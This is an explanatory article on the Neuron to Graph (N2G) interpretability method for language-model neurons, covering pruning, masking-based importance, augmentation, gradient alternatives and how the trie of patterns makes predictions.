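# Explaining Language Model Neurons with Graphs Built from Training Examples and Saliency

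## Neurons, activations and activating examples

Neuron to Graph (N2G) is a method for explaining what a single neuron in a language model responds to. It starts from the training passages that activate the neuron most, finds the words in each passage that the activity depends on, and joins those words into a small graph that a person can inspect and test with a program. Alex Foote, Neel Nanda, Fazl Barez and colleagues published it in 2023. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained neural networks into parts that people can understand.

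### What a neuron computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Trending" might be split into "Trend" and "ing"), and its basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Most language models today are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, at every token position, and each of its layers in turn adds its output to that vector. Attention layers carry information between positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers that alternate with them process each position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) write in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters and do most of the detection of properties of the text.

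A neuron, in this literature, is one unit of an MLP layer. Call the vector at one token position x. The neuron has a list of weights w, one for each entry of x, and a constant b called the bias. Its activation is

a = σ(w · x + b)

where w · x means: multiply each entry of x by its weight and add up the products. The activation function σ is a fixed curve. The simplest one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. To take made-up values, if w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, then x = (2, −1, 0.5) gives 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, while x = (0, 3, 0) gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Real vectors are far longer, but the result is still one number per token, so a text of 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 activations from each neuron. The neuron also has an output vector, which the layer multiplies by a and adds to the running total at that position.

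*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster et al., 2020) compares a neuron's operation to a lookup. The neuron's input weights act as a key that matches certain patterns in the training text, and its output vector is the value, which raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. The paper reports that keys in lower layers tend to match shallow patterns and keys in upper layers more semantic ones.

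An MLP layer processes each position separately, but its neurons can still depend on context because the attention layers below it have already mixed information from other tokens into x. For example, a neuron can be active on the token "die" in German text and inactive on the same token in English. The models here are autoregressive, meaning that they predict text from left to right, and attention at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. Nothing that comes after a token can therefore change a neuron's activation on it. In *N2G*, the workshop paper that introduced the method, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use this fact to begin by discarding every sentence after the token they want to explain.

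The formula above describes an older type of neuron than the one in most current models. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note that Llama, OLMo and Gemma all use gated neurons, which have two input weight vectors. A gated neuron applies a smooth relative of ReLU to the first dot product and multiplies the result by the second. Each dot product can be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations, and the same neuron may do quite different things in each. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose weights relate to the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the first product is positive and the second negative, and the strongest of these activations come mostly before adverbs like "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest activations clearly concern "again" only when both products are negative, which happens in about 17% of cases, and they are often on the token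 "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would not have shown this. N2G starts from such a list, so it would presumably not find the pattern either unless someone ran it on each sign combination separately.

### Reading a neuron by hand

A neuron's weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually run the model over a large amount of text, record the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for something they have in common. These passages are called the neuron's activating examples.

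Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used this practice in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, looked at about 20 snippets per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, with the active tokens in shades of red. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. About 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers met this standard. While exploring their models, the team also found a neuron that is active on numbers only when they give a count of people, and another that is active on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits.

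The base64 neuron sits in a one-layer model, so its output weights show which next tokens it favours. These were random-looking mixed-case strings, which gave a second source of evidence for the interpretation. Most neurons get no such check, and a guess based on activating examples alone can easily be wrong. The evaluators saw passages where the neuron was active but hardly any where the supposed pattern occurred and the neuron was inactive, so a neuron active on only half of all music-related phrases could be mistaken for "the music neuron". The evaluators also differed in their judgements, with one passing only about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two passing about 40%.

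In their second and longer paper, *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) raise the same worry. They object that reading examples takes too long, that it can create an illusion of understanding when the real behaviour is more complex, and that it is hard to measure how accurate a reader's guess is.

Collecting the examples is no longer the slow part. In 2022 Nanda published Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of small language models, showing the 20 texts on which that neuron reaches its highest activations. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that the site covers 25 models. Both *DeepDecipher* and the longer paper by Foote and colleagues give the length of each text as 1,024 tokens, while Gerstner and Schütze give 2,048. The texts were found by searching 2 billion tokens for each model trained on the Pile, a big public collection of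 text, and 9 billion for each model trained on OpenWebText.

Reading activating examples by hand does not scale. The model that Foote and colleagues studied has six MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 18,432 neurons. At Anthropic's pace of one to two minutes per neuron, a single reader would need between 300 and 600 hours and would produce only quick, unchecked guesses. This model is tiny by current standards. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes a dataset of more than 14 million activating snippets for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is itself small beside commercial systems. Gerstner and Schütze show only a few selected neurons on their website because, they say, no human could look at all of them.

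A Neuroscope page shows the token on which a neuron's activation peaks, but not which earlier tokens that activation depends on, and there may be up to a thousand of them. Saliency methods address this kind of problem by scoring how much each part of an input contributes to some number that a network computes. The input might be an image and the number the network's confidence that it shows a dog. Here, the input is a sequence of tokens and the number is one neuron's activation on one of them. Some saliency methods use gradients, which measure how fast the number changes under tiny changes to the input. N2G uses a perturbation method, which alters or hides one part of the input and measures how the number changes.

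### Neurons that respond to several things

Reading examples works best when a neuron responds to one thing, and many do not. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They call such neurons polysemantic, and think it more likely that the network has put several unrelated features into one unit than that these inputs share some deep similarity. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, and call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature. They admit that the distinction can be hard to draw, because it depends on what one counts as a single feature.

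Superposition is the favoured hypothesis for why some neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a layer has d neurons and the text has more than d features worth representing. The layer cannot give each feature its own neuron, but it can represent each feature as a pattern across several neurons, with the patterns overlapping a little. The overlaps cause interference, so one feature can look faintly present when only another is. If most features are rare, this interference does little harm because two overlapping features seldom occur together. Superposition is a problem for any method that explains one neuron at a time, because a perfect description of a single neuron may be a list of unrelated fragments, while the feature of interest is spread over many neurons.

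Elhage and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the activation function. Theirs is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Let z be the list of values w · x + b for all the neurons in a layer at one token. The softmax function turns z into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest values taking most of the total. SoLU then multiplies each value by its share:

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

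SoLU turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) of four neurons into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the large values suppress the small ones. A feature that one neuron carries alone, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes. A feature spread evenly over the four shrinks, with (1, 1, 1, 1) becoming (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favours features that line up with single neurons. As a side effect, a SoLU neuron's activation depends on the other neurons in its layer as well as on its own weights.

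Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding a further normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output, but they came to suspect that this step reintroduces superposition, because it can enlarge a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. They therefore read and judged the activations from before the rescaling. On those, the share of neurons that passed the two-minute test rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%, and the team did not know why. They later grew more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron's strongest examples can only show whether it responds to one thing when it is strongly active.

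### Who made N2G, and what it claims

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a SoLU model because its neurons should be easier to explain. The model has six layers and was trained on the Pile; Garde and colleagues list it as solu-6l-pile. Nanda co-wrote the SoLU and N2G papers and made Neuroscope. Using a SoLU model is reasonable for a first test, but it means that N2G was scored under favourable conditions. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that typical transformers have more polysemantic neurons, which could make the graphs less complete.

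The workshop paper came out in April 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its five authors were Foote, Nanda, Esben Kran, Ioannis Konstas and Barez. Foote and Kran worked at Apart Research, an AI safety research group to which Barez also belonged. The longer paper followed in May, with Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh as a sixth author. It reported tests on every neuron in the model, while the first paper covered a sample of 50 from each layer.

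Both papers build a graph in four steps.

1. Pruning cuts each activating example down to the shortest run of tokens that still produces at least half of the original activation on the pivot token, the one where the activation is highest.
2. The saliency step hides the tokens in that run one at a time and records how much of the activation disappears, which gives each token its importance.
3. Augmentation uses a second language model to swap important tokens for likely substitutes, so that the graph covers more than the exact wording of the original examples.
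4. Graph building merges all these token sequences into a single structure, in which every path ends at a token that activates the neuron and passes through the context that the activation requires.

N2G is based on the claim that this graph can stand in for the neuron. The graph predicts an activation for each token in text that wasn't used to build it, and comparing these predictions with the neuron's true activations on the same text shows how good the explanation is. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also reports scores for explanations, which GPT-4 wrote in English. N2G adds an explanation that makes its own predictions, without a person or language model to interpret it. We can therefore count its errors, which are tokens where the graph predicts strong activation but the neuron has little or none, or where the neuron activates strongly but the graph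 has no matching path.

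## Finding the context a neuron needs

Most tokens in an activating example usually don't affect the neuron's activation. Pruning finds how far back from the pivot the useful context reaches, and the saliency step then checks each token within that range.

### Pruning

Foote and colleagues describe the procedure in words in their workshop paper:

1. Run the model on the whole text and take the token with the highest activation as the pivot.
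2. Delete every sentence after the pivot and every token before it.
3. Run the model on what is left and read off the activation on the pivot.
4. If this is less than half of the original activation, put back the nearest deleted token on the left and repeat from step 3. Otherwise stop.

In symbols, let a(s) be the activation on the pivot when the text starts at position s, so that a(1) is the activation in the full text. Pruning chooses the largest s for which

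a(s) / a(1) ≥ 0.5

For example, one neuron in layer 1 activates on "except" when it follows words such as "everyone". Suppose (these numbers are invented) that its activation on "except" is 6 in a long text containing "everyone except". With only the pivot, "except", the activation might be 1, which is too low. Adding "everyone" back might raise it to 5, so pruning stops there, leaving only "everyone except".

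N2G keeps the shortest unbroken run of tokens that ends at the pivot and passes the test. This run may be much longer than the list of tokens that matter. If a neuron depends on a single word 200 tokens back, N2G has to keep the 199 tokens in between and run the model about 200 times to reach that word. N2G can also stop while up to half of the activation is missing, and the context that produced the missing part cannot enter the graph from that example. Foote and colleagues say only that they chose the 50% mark on "empirical guidance".

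### Importance

To hide a token of the pruned text, N2G replaces it with a special padding token and runs the model again. If a is the activation on the pivot in the pruned text and a_masked is the activation with token k replaced, the importance of token k is

I = 1 − a_masked / a

An importance of 0 means that masking the token doesn't change the activation, and 1 means that masking it removes the activation entirely. Importance can slightly exceed 1 because SoLU activations can fall slightly below zero. N2G keeps a token as part of the pattern if its importance is above 0.75, a threshold that Foote and colleagues also chose by experiment. Other tokens become ignore nodes, which match any token.

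Equation 3 in the longer paper inverts the ratio, dividing the original activation by the masked one. If masking a token lowers the activation from 10 to 1, the formula above gives 0.9, while the printed equation gives 1 − 10/1 = −9. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Foote and colleagues explain just after the equation that a token matters if masking it makes the activation much lower, which agrees with the workshop paper.

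The a in the formula is measured on the pruned text, where the neuron's activation may be only half of its original value. A token that just reaches the threshold can therefore account for as little as 37.5% (0.75 × 0.5) of the activation on the full text.

### How much context neurons need

Foote and colleagues also used truncation to compare layers. They progressively removed the tokens before the pivot and plotted the remaining activation, calling the resulting curve an activation trajectory. They averaged these curves over 100 neurons in each of the model's six layers. The average curve gets shallower in later layers, so neurons there need a much longer context on average.

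A hundred neurons is about 3% of a layer. A typical neuron's activation jumps when the context grows to include a token it depends on, but the average over neurons rises smoothly because they jump at different distances from the pivot, such as 3 tokens for one neuron and 30 for another.

The longer paper illustrates this with a neuron in layer 4. The five tokens nearest the pivot spell out "category: reptiles", and all five are important. The neuron also depends on the token "idae" earlier in the text, which could be the end of "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for a family of geckos. The distance between "idae" and the pivot varies between examples, but the activation and the token's importance both spike wherever it occurs. The graph built from these examples includes "idae" and "category: reptiles" and leaves out the unimportant tokens between them.

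This neuron suits N2G well because a few specific tokens make nearly all the difference.

### Cues that add up, overlap or suppress

Both thresholds work best for neurons that need every part of a phrase. For example, if a ReLU neuron has a bias of −8 and two cues that contribute 6 each, its activation with both cues present is 12 − 8 = 4. Masking either cue gives 6 − 8 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so both cues have an importance of 1 and go into the graph. The tokens of "category: reptiles" presumably behave roughly this way.

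N2G does badly when the effects of the cues add up. Suppose the pivot alone produces an activation of 2 and each of the three tokens just before it adds 3, for a total of 11. The pruned text must still produce an activation of at least 5.5, half the total.

| Text | Activation on the pivot | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot alone | 2 | 18% |
| One cue and the pivot | 5 | 45% |
| Two cues and the pivot | 8 | 73% |
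| Three cues and the pivot | 11 | 100% |

Pruning stops after two cues, with the activation at 8. Masking either cue lowers it to 5, so each has an importance of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, half of what N2G requires to keep a token. N2G therefore discards both, leaving only the pivot in the pattern, and the graph predicts that the neuron fires on this token in any context. But in unrelated text the pivot's activation is only 2, far below the level that counts as firing. The other 9 of the 11 units of activation come from context.

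Other numbers would lead to the same problem. When cues only add to the activation, each cue's importance is its share of the activation in the pruned text. These shares cannot sum to more than 1, so at most one token can exceed 0.75. If a neuron adds up several cues of similar strength, the method will always discard all of them. Foote and colleagues find that graphs in later layers over-generalise, and discarding these cues could be one reason.

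A lower threshold would help only partly. At 0.3, N2G would keep both cues, and the graph would require both. But this neuron exceeds half of its maximum activation with any two of the three cues, so the graph would miss texts that contain the farthest cue and only one of the nearer ones, unless another activating example supplied that combination. N2G could also mask tokens in pairs, but here that leaves an activation of 2 out of 8, a joint importance of exactly 0.75, which still doesn't exceed the threshold. Masking pairs also takes a lot of computation, since a run of 50 tokens contains 1,225 pairs.

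The activation trajectory would at least reveal the problem. An additive neuron's activation rises in several similar steps, for example from 2 to 5 to 8 to 11, while the activation of a neuron with one decisive cue rises in a single large step. N2G already computes the first part of this trajectory during pruning but uses it only to decide where to stop.

Redundant cues lead to gaps in the graph. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on the pivot if one or both of two cues come before it, and 0 otherwise. In a text with both cues, pruning stops as soon as it reaches the nearer one, which has an importance of 1 and enters the graph. The farther cue is no longer in the text, so the graph will miss it unless another example contains it without the nearer one.

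Skipping the pruning would make this worse. In the full text, masking either cue leaves the other in place and the activation stays at 10, so both would have an importance of 0 and N2G would discard both. Pruning removes one redundant cue, so masking the other lowers the activation and N2G keeps it. But if the neuron also requires a third token farther back, pruning has to keep both cues to reach it, and only the third token passes the importance test.

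Some tokens lower the activation. Suppose a neuron needs a cue, and the word "not" between the cue and the pivot reduces the activation from 9 to 4. Masking "not" restores the activation to 9, so the importance of "not" is 1 − 9/4 = −1.25. N2G treats this like any other value below 0.75 and lets any token fill the position. The graph then predicts the same activation with "not" as without it. If the suppressing word comes before everything the neuron needs, pruning removes it before the importance test.

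N2G will seldom measure a strong suppressor, because it works from the texts where the neuron is most active, and suppressors are least likely to occur there. Using more examples of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Someone would have to look at texts that contain the right cues and the pivot but leave the neuron inactive.

### Is a padding token really a blank?

All of these examples assume that masking a token removes its contribution and changes nothing else. Programmers normally use padding tokens to make texts the same length, so that a model can process several at once. A padding token used as a mask in the middle of a sentence is an unusual input, and the model may react to the padding token itself as well as to the missing word.

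*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. The model in that work learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token came to represent the absence of information at a position. Autoregressive models, including the one that Foote and colleagues studied, have no such token. They never learned to treat padding, or an embedding made up of zeros, as "nothing here". (An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.)

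The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels shifts a model's predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with its use of the visible parts. When pixels were blacked out this way, LIME, a popular method that explains predictions by hiding parts of the input, gave explanations indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan pushes the prediction towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

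If padding disturbs a neuron in the same way, its activation will fall whichever token N2G masks, so importance will be too high and irrelevant tokens will enter the graph as requirements. The high threshold gives some protection, because a disturbance that removes 20% of the activation won't lift an irrelevant token past 0.75. The reptile neuron is also mildly reassuring. Its importance rises where its activation trajectory jumps, and the trajectory comes from cutting the text, without padding. If padding lowered this neuron's activation whichever token was masked, "idae" would hardly stand out. But this is only one neuron, and a more convincing check would be to pad clearly irrelevant tokens across many neurons and measure whether the activations change.

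One could delete the token instead of using padding. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that dropping patches works much better than blacking out pixels in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and can run without some of them. Deleting a word from text, however, normally puts its neighbours side by side and creates a new phrase, which the neuron may respond to differently.

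Another option is to replace the token with everything that could plausibly stand in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this idea to score how much each token of a prompt contributed to a response:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token k unknown) ]

To get the denominator, they put each token in the vocabulary at position k in turn and compute the probability of the response. They then average these probabilities, weighting each one by the replacement token's probability under the model given the rest of the prompt, including the tokens after position k. This method needs no artificial token and would also work for a neuron, with a_masked as the weighted average of its activation over all the replacements.

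In this scheme, a negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. In one prompt, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. The method gave "entence" as a replacement, and changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the model's answer more coherent. N2G doesn't use negative scores, but they could be a starting point for finding tokens that suppress a neuron.

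Averaging over replacements changes what an importance score measures. Shilpika and colleagues found that scores near zero mostly belong to tokens that are easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. After "Gekkon", almost every probable replacement for "idae" is "idae" itself, so the average activation would barely change and "idae" would look unimportant even though the reptile neuron depends on it. Padding is more useful for a neuron graph because it tests whether the neuron still activates without the token. Averaging also takes a lot of compute, because a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of entries and each position needs its own set of runs. The team tested averaging on seven prompts and eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters.

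### Gradients as an alternative

Masking is a form of occlusion, a perturbation that hides part of the input. The main alternative is to compute the gradient of the activation with respect to each token's embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of this gradient to measure the token's influence. This takes one backward pass through the model for all tokens, while occlusion needs a separate run for each.

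Gradients save few model runs in N2G's saliency step, since pruned texts are often short. They could save more during pruning, where they might locate a cue 200 tokens back without 200 runs.

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, and removing a whole word may affect the activation quite differently. For the neuron with two redundant cues, the gradient is zero for both, because slightly weakening either one has no effect while the other is present. This problem, called saturation, also partly affects occlusion. *GrAInS* (2025) lists saturation and instability among the drawbacks of plain gradients.

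Integrated gradients is the usual remedy. It starts from a baseline b that stands for an empty input, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. For one part j of the input, and a function f that gives the number to explain, the score is

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Suppose that the redundant neuron computes min(10, 10A + 10B), where A and B go from 0 (cue absent) to 1 (cue present). On the way up, both cues have a gradient of 10 until the halfway point, where the activation reaches its ceiling, and 0 after that. Each ends up with a score of 5. Integrated gradients thus finds both cues in the full text, where masking them one at a time finds neither.

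It would not help with the additive neuron, where each cue scores 3 out of 11, the same as with masking. That is 27%, still far below the 0.75 threshold. N2G would need a different rule for selecting tokens, whichever scoring method it used.

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, which again requires choosing how to represent a missing token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three choices for the language model RoBERTa: its mask token, its padding token, and the average of all its embeddings. According to the paper, results are reliable only if the baseline is appropriate. It's unclear which baseline would be appropriate for an autoregressive model.

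Recent tests of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match what the model relies on, don't settle which approach is better. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in an existing test, which kept each token with a probability equal to its score and measured how well the model's output was preserved. Methods that gave every token a high score did better because they kept more of the text. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the test, while the gradient methods kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09.

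Huang and Chan corrected for this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text. They then compared methods on five datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Of the methods they tested, the most similar to N2G's masking is Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. When the test was to preserve the output using the high-scoring tokens, Value Zeroing averaged 0.495 on one model and 0.463 on the other. A simple gradient method, which multiplies each gradient by the input, scored nearly the same, averaging 0.504 and 0.467, while random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365.

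The reverse test removes the high-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes. In this test, the gradient method beat random scores on only one model, and Value Zeroing did so only on the other. Integrated gradients had no consistent lead on either test, although *GrAInS* reports that it was the most reliable of the gradient methods compared there. On the Llama model and one sentiment dataset, most methods beat random scores at preserving the output only when the test kept at least half of the text, which suggests that finding a handful of decisive words may be difficult.

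Huang and Chan also tested ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible substitutes from a second language model. It averaged only 0.459 and 0.419 on the output-preserving test, below Value Zeroing, even though it seems like a natural improvement for N2G, which already uses such a model to create variants of its examples. ReAGent takes a lot of compute and they used a reduced version, so the full method might do better.

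More elaborate gradient methods do seem to improve on plain gradients. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model had chosen a wrong token. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. Plain gradients required masking 3.7 tokens on average and failed in two cases. AttnLRP, which changes the rules of the backward pass to divide the output among the inputs more sensibly, required 1.7 and always worked. In one case, the model had used a comma despite an instruction not to. Plain gradients gave the highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean" from the task description, whereas AttnLRP gave them to "not allowed" and "commas".

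Liu and colleagues also report gains over established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, their improved versions use the model's whole distribution over next tokens or its confidence. A neuron's activation is a single number, so it's doubtful how much of this would carry over to N2G.

Different methods can also disagree about the same text and model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that some systematically favour particular words or positions, and that the method whose explanations differ most from the others' is also the most biased. It would therefore be risky to replace N2G's masking with a gradient method based on a few sensible-looking examples.

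These comparisons concern a model's final predictions, and neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently. Several of the tests also mask or zero tokens, which favours methods whose results agree with masking and which rely on the same unnatural inputs. Occlusion still seems a reasonable choice for N2G, because a graph has to predict whether a neuron fires when certain words are present or absent, and masking tests that directly, one word at a time.

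## Building and reading the graph

Pruning and masking reduce each activating example to a pattern made up of the pivot, the earlier tokens it depends on, and gaps that any token may fill. Foote and colleagues built each graph in their tests from only ten examples, so these patterns cover a small part of the text that might activate a neuron. N2G therefore generates variations on the examples before joining the patterns into a graph.

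### Augmentation

To create variations, N2G masks one important token at a time and uses a second language model to fill the gap. The workshop paper uses BERT, and the longer paper uses DistilBERT, a compressed version that runs 60% faster. Both models use the text on both sides of the gap.

Take an invented neuron that responds to drinks and has an activation of 9 on "wine" in "glass of wine". With "glass" masked, the helper model might suggest "bottle" and "price". N2G puts each suggestion into the gap, runs the original model again and, in the longer paper's version, keeps the variation if

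a(variation) / a(pruned text) ≥ 0.5

where both activations are on the pivot. If "bottle of wine" gives 7, the ratio is 0.78 and N2G keeps it. If "price of wine" gives 2, the ratio is 0.22 and N2G drops it.

At this step, the workshop version accepts BERT's top suggestions if their probability is high enough, without checking activations. Bad suggestions drop out later, because only tokens with more than half of the neuron's maximum activation can start a path in the graph.

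This search stays close to the original examples. With three important tokens and ten suggested replacements for each, N2G tries 30 variations, while trying every combination would give 11³ − 1 = 1,330.

Some of the missing combinations matter because certain tokens have to change together. Suppose a neuron activates on "airport" after a Californian city's name, and the only example is "Los Angeles airport". To reach "San Francisco airport", N2G would have to go through "San Angeles airport" or "Los Francisco airport". A helper model is unlikely to generate either, and the neuron may well be inactive on both. Repeating the augmentation on its own output wouldn't help, since N2G has already discarded the intermediate step.

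The longer paper also restricts the masking to tokens before the pivot. Augmentation can find new contexts for "wine", but it can't discover that the neuron also activates on "whisky", which has to come from another example. N2G also doesn't try real words in the gaps. It marks a position as a gap because a padding token there made little difference, and then treats every word in the vocabulary as if it would make equally little difference.

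Finally, the helper model suggests words that are likely in the sentence, whether or not they activate the neuron. It may never suggest a rare word or misspelling that activates the neuron strongly.

### Generating inputs from scratch

An alternative is to start from the neuron and construct text that activates it. Researchers have constructed images this way for years, adjusting the pixels in whatever direction increases a neuron's activation. Text is harder because words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can.

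Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several ways around this. Adjusting the embeddings directly didn't work well. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The successful method gives each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings:

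p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ]

Here q is the list of probabilities the method optimises, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ gradually concentrates each mixture on a single word. The noise makes choosing a word equivalent to sampling it from q. This is called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

Poerner and colleagues tested it on Imaginet, a small model trained on about 566,000 image captions. Half of Imaginet predicts the next word, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. In all four comparisons, the constructed five-word inputs activated their targets significantly more than the best five-word sequences in the captions.

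One target was the unit that scores "race" as the next word. The sequence from the captions that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45, which suggests a unit for horse racing. The constructed input, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 (the spelling comes from Imaginet's dictionary). So the unit also responds to motorbikes, which the search of the captions had missed. N2G's augmentation would probably miss them too if its only example were the one about horses, because it can replace "horse" but can't search for an unrelated topic.

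Foote and colleagues cite this result as evidence of what dataset examples leave out. However, Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation means a better representation, while a neuron graph has to predict activations on ordinary text. A string like the one above will never occur in ordinary text, so adding it to the graph as a single pattern would achieve nothing. Someone would first have to work out that "motocycles" is the interesting part and find normal sentences that contain it.

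*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) also objects that forcing the technique's inputs to become real words imposes the strongest possible constraint and bias on them. N2G would need that constraint anyway, since its graphs consist of tokens. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, concludes that the technique still needs thorough evaluation.

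It also proved difficult to scale up. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, report that earlier attempts to use Gumbel-softmax on BERT failed. They propose a method that works with whole tokens throughout and searches for a prompt t with a high value of

f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

where f(t) is the activation. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the text is to a language model, so a larger λ favours more natural prompts. The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different λ. In every round it uses gradients to find promising tokens for each position, creates 32 copies of each prompt with one token replaced, and keeps the best results.

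This method also changes one token at a time. Unlike N2G, it does so for 300 rounds and uses the neuron's gradient to help choose tokens, so the final text can be very different from the starting text.

Thompson and colleagues applied this search to Pythia-12B and found a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It also responds to "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". The combination "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone, and would rarely turn up in a search of real text. But over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5 the neuron responds to many other things, so the worst runs missed its main behaviour completely. Each run also evaluates about 77,000 prompts (256 in each of 300 rounds), which is a lot of computation if one wants a graph for every neuron in a model. *ContextBench*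 (2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen part of a model, describes variants of this search that use a language model to make the text more fluent.

A simpler option is to have a language model write complete new examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) does this for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations with a few active features from a very large set. The language model is given texts that activate a feature and is asked to write 11 more that share their common traits and vary in the same ways. With these instructions, a model shown texts about Los Angeles could easily write one about San Francisco.

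*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to look for failures as well. Given a proposed explanation, the model writes texts that contain the supposed pattern but aren't about reasoning, to see if they activate the feature anyway. It also paraphrases activating texts to see if the activation disappears. N2G comes across failures of this second kind, such as "price of wine" above, but discards them, though they would help a person understand where the neuron's behaviour stops.

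### The trie

N2G stores the patterns in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share nodes. It enters each pattern backwards, starting with the pivot, because it also makes its prediction for a token by starting at that token and reading backwards.

Suppose that the drinks neuron has a maximum activation of 10 on the training data, and that pruning, masking and augmentation have produced these four patterns:

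| Text | Pattern | Activation on the pivot | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass of wine | glass, of, wine | 9 | 0.9 |
| bottle of wine | bottle, of, wine | 7 | 0.7 |
| cup of tea | cup, of, tea | 8 | 0.8 |
| poured her some hot tea | poured, any, any, any, tea | 6 | 0.6 |

The stored value is the normalised activation, which is the activation on the pivot divided by the neuron's maximum activation. In the last text, only "poured" passed the importance test, so the three words between it and the pivot become ignore nodes.

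N2G begins with an empty root. The first pattern adds "wine" below the root, then "of" below "wine" and "glass" below "of", followed by an end node with the value 0.9. The second pattern reuses "wine" and "of" and adds only "bottle" and its own end node. "Tea" needs a new branch from the root, with its own copy of "of". The finished trie looks like this:

```
root
├── wine
│   └── of
│       ├── glass ── end (0.9)
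│       └── bottle ── end (0.7)
└── tea
    ├── of
    │   └── cup ── end (0.8)
    └── any
        └── any
            └── any
                └── poured ── end (0.6)
```

The two papers differ slightly on how many patterns each text adds to the graph. In the workshop version, every token with a normalised activation above 0.5 gets a branch from the root, so one text can add several patterns. The longer paper describes one pattern per text, ending at the pivot.

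The two versions also differ on where a pattern ends. The workshop version puts the end marker on the earliest important token. The longer paper puts it after the whole pruned text, even if the earliest tokens there are ignore nodes. A match then requires enough tokens to fill those positions, whatever the tokens are, which only matters near the start of a text.

### Making a prediction

The trie gives a prediction for each token in the sentence "She poured a cup of tea." It predicts 0 for "She", "poured", "a", "cup" and "of" because they are not directly below the root.

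"Tea" is below the root, so N2G moves one token back, to "of". This token matches both the node "of" and the first ignore node, so N2G has to follow both branches. On the first branch, the next token back is "cup", which matches and leads to an end node with the value 0.8. On the other branch, the three ignore nodes match "of", "cup" and "a", and the next token is "poured", which leads to an end node with the value 0.6.

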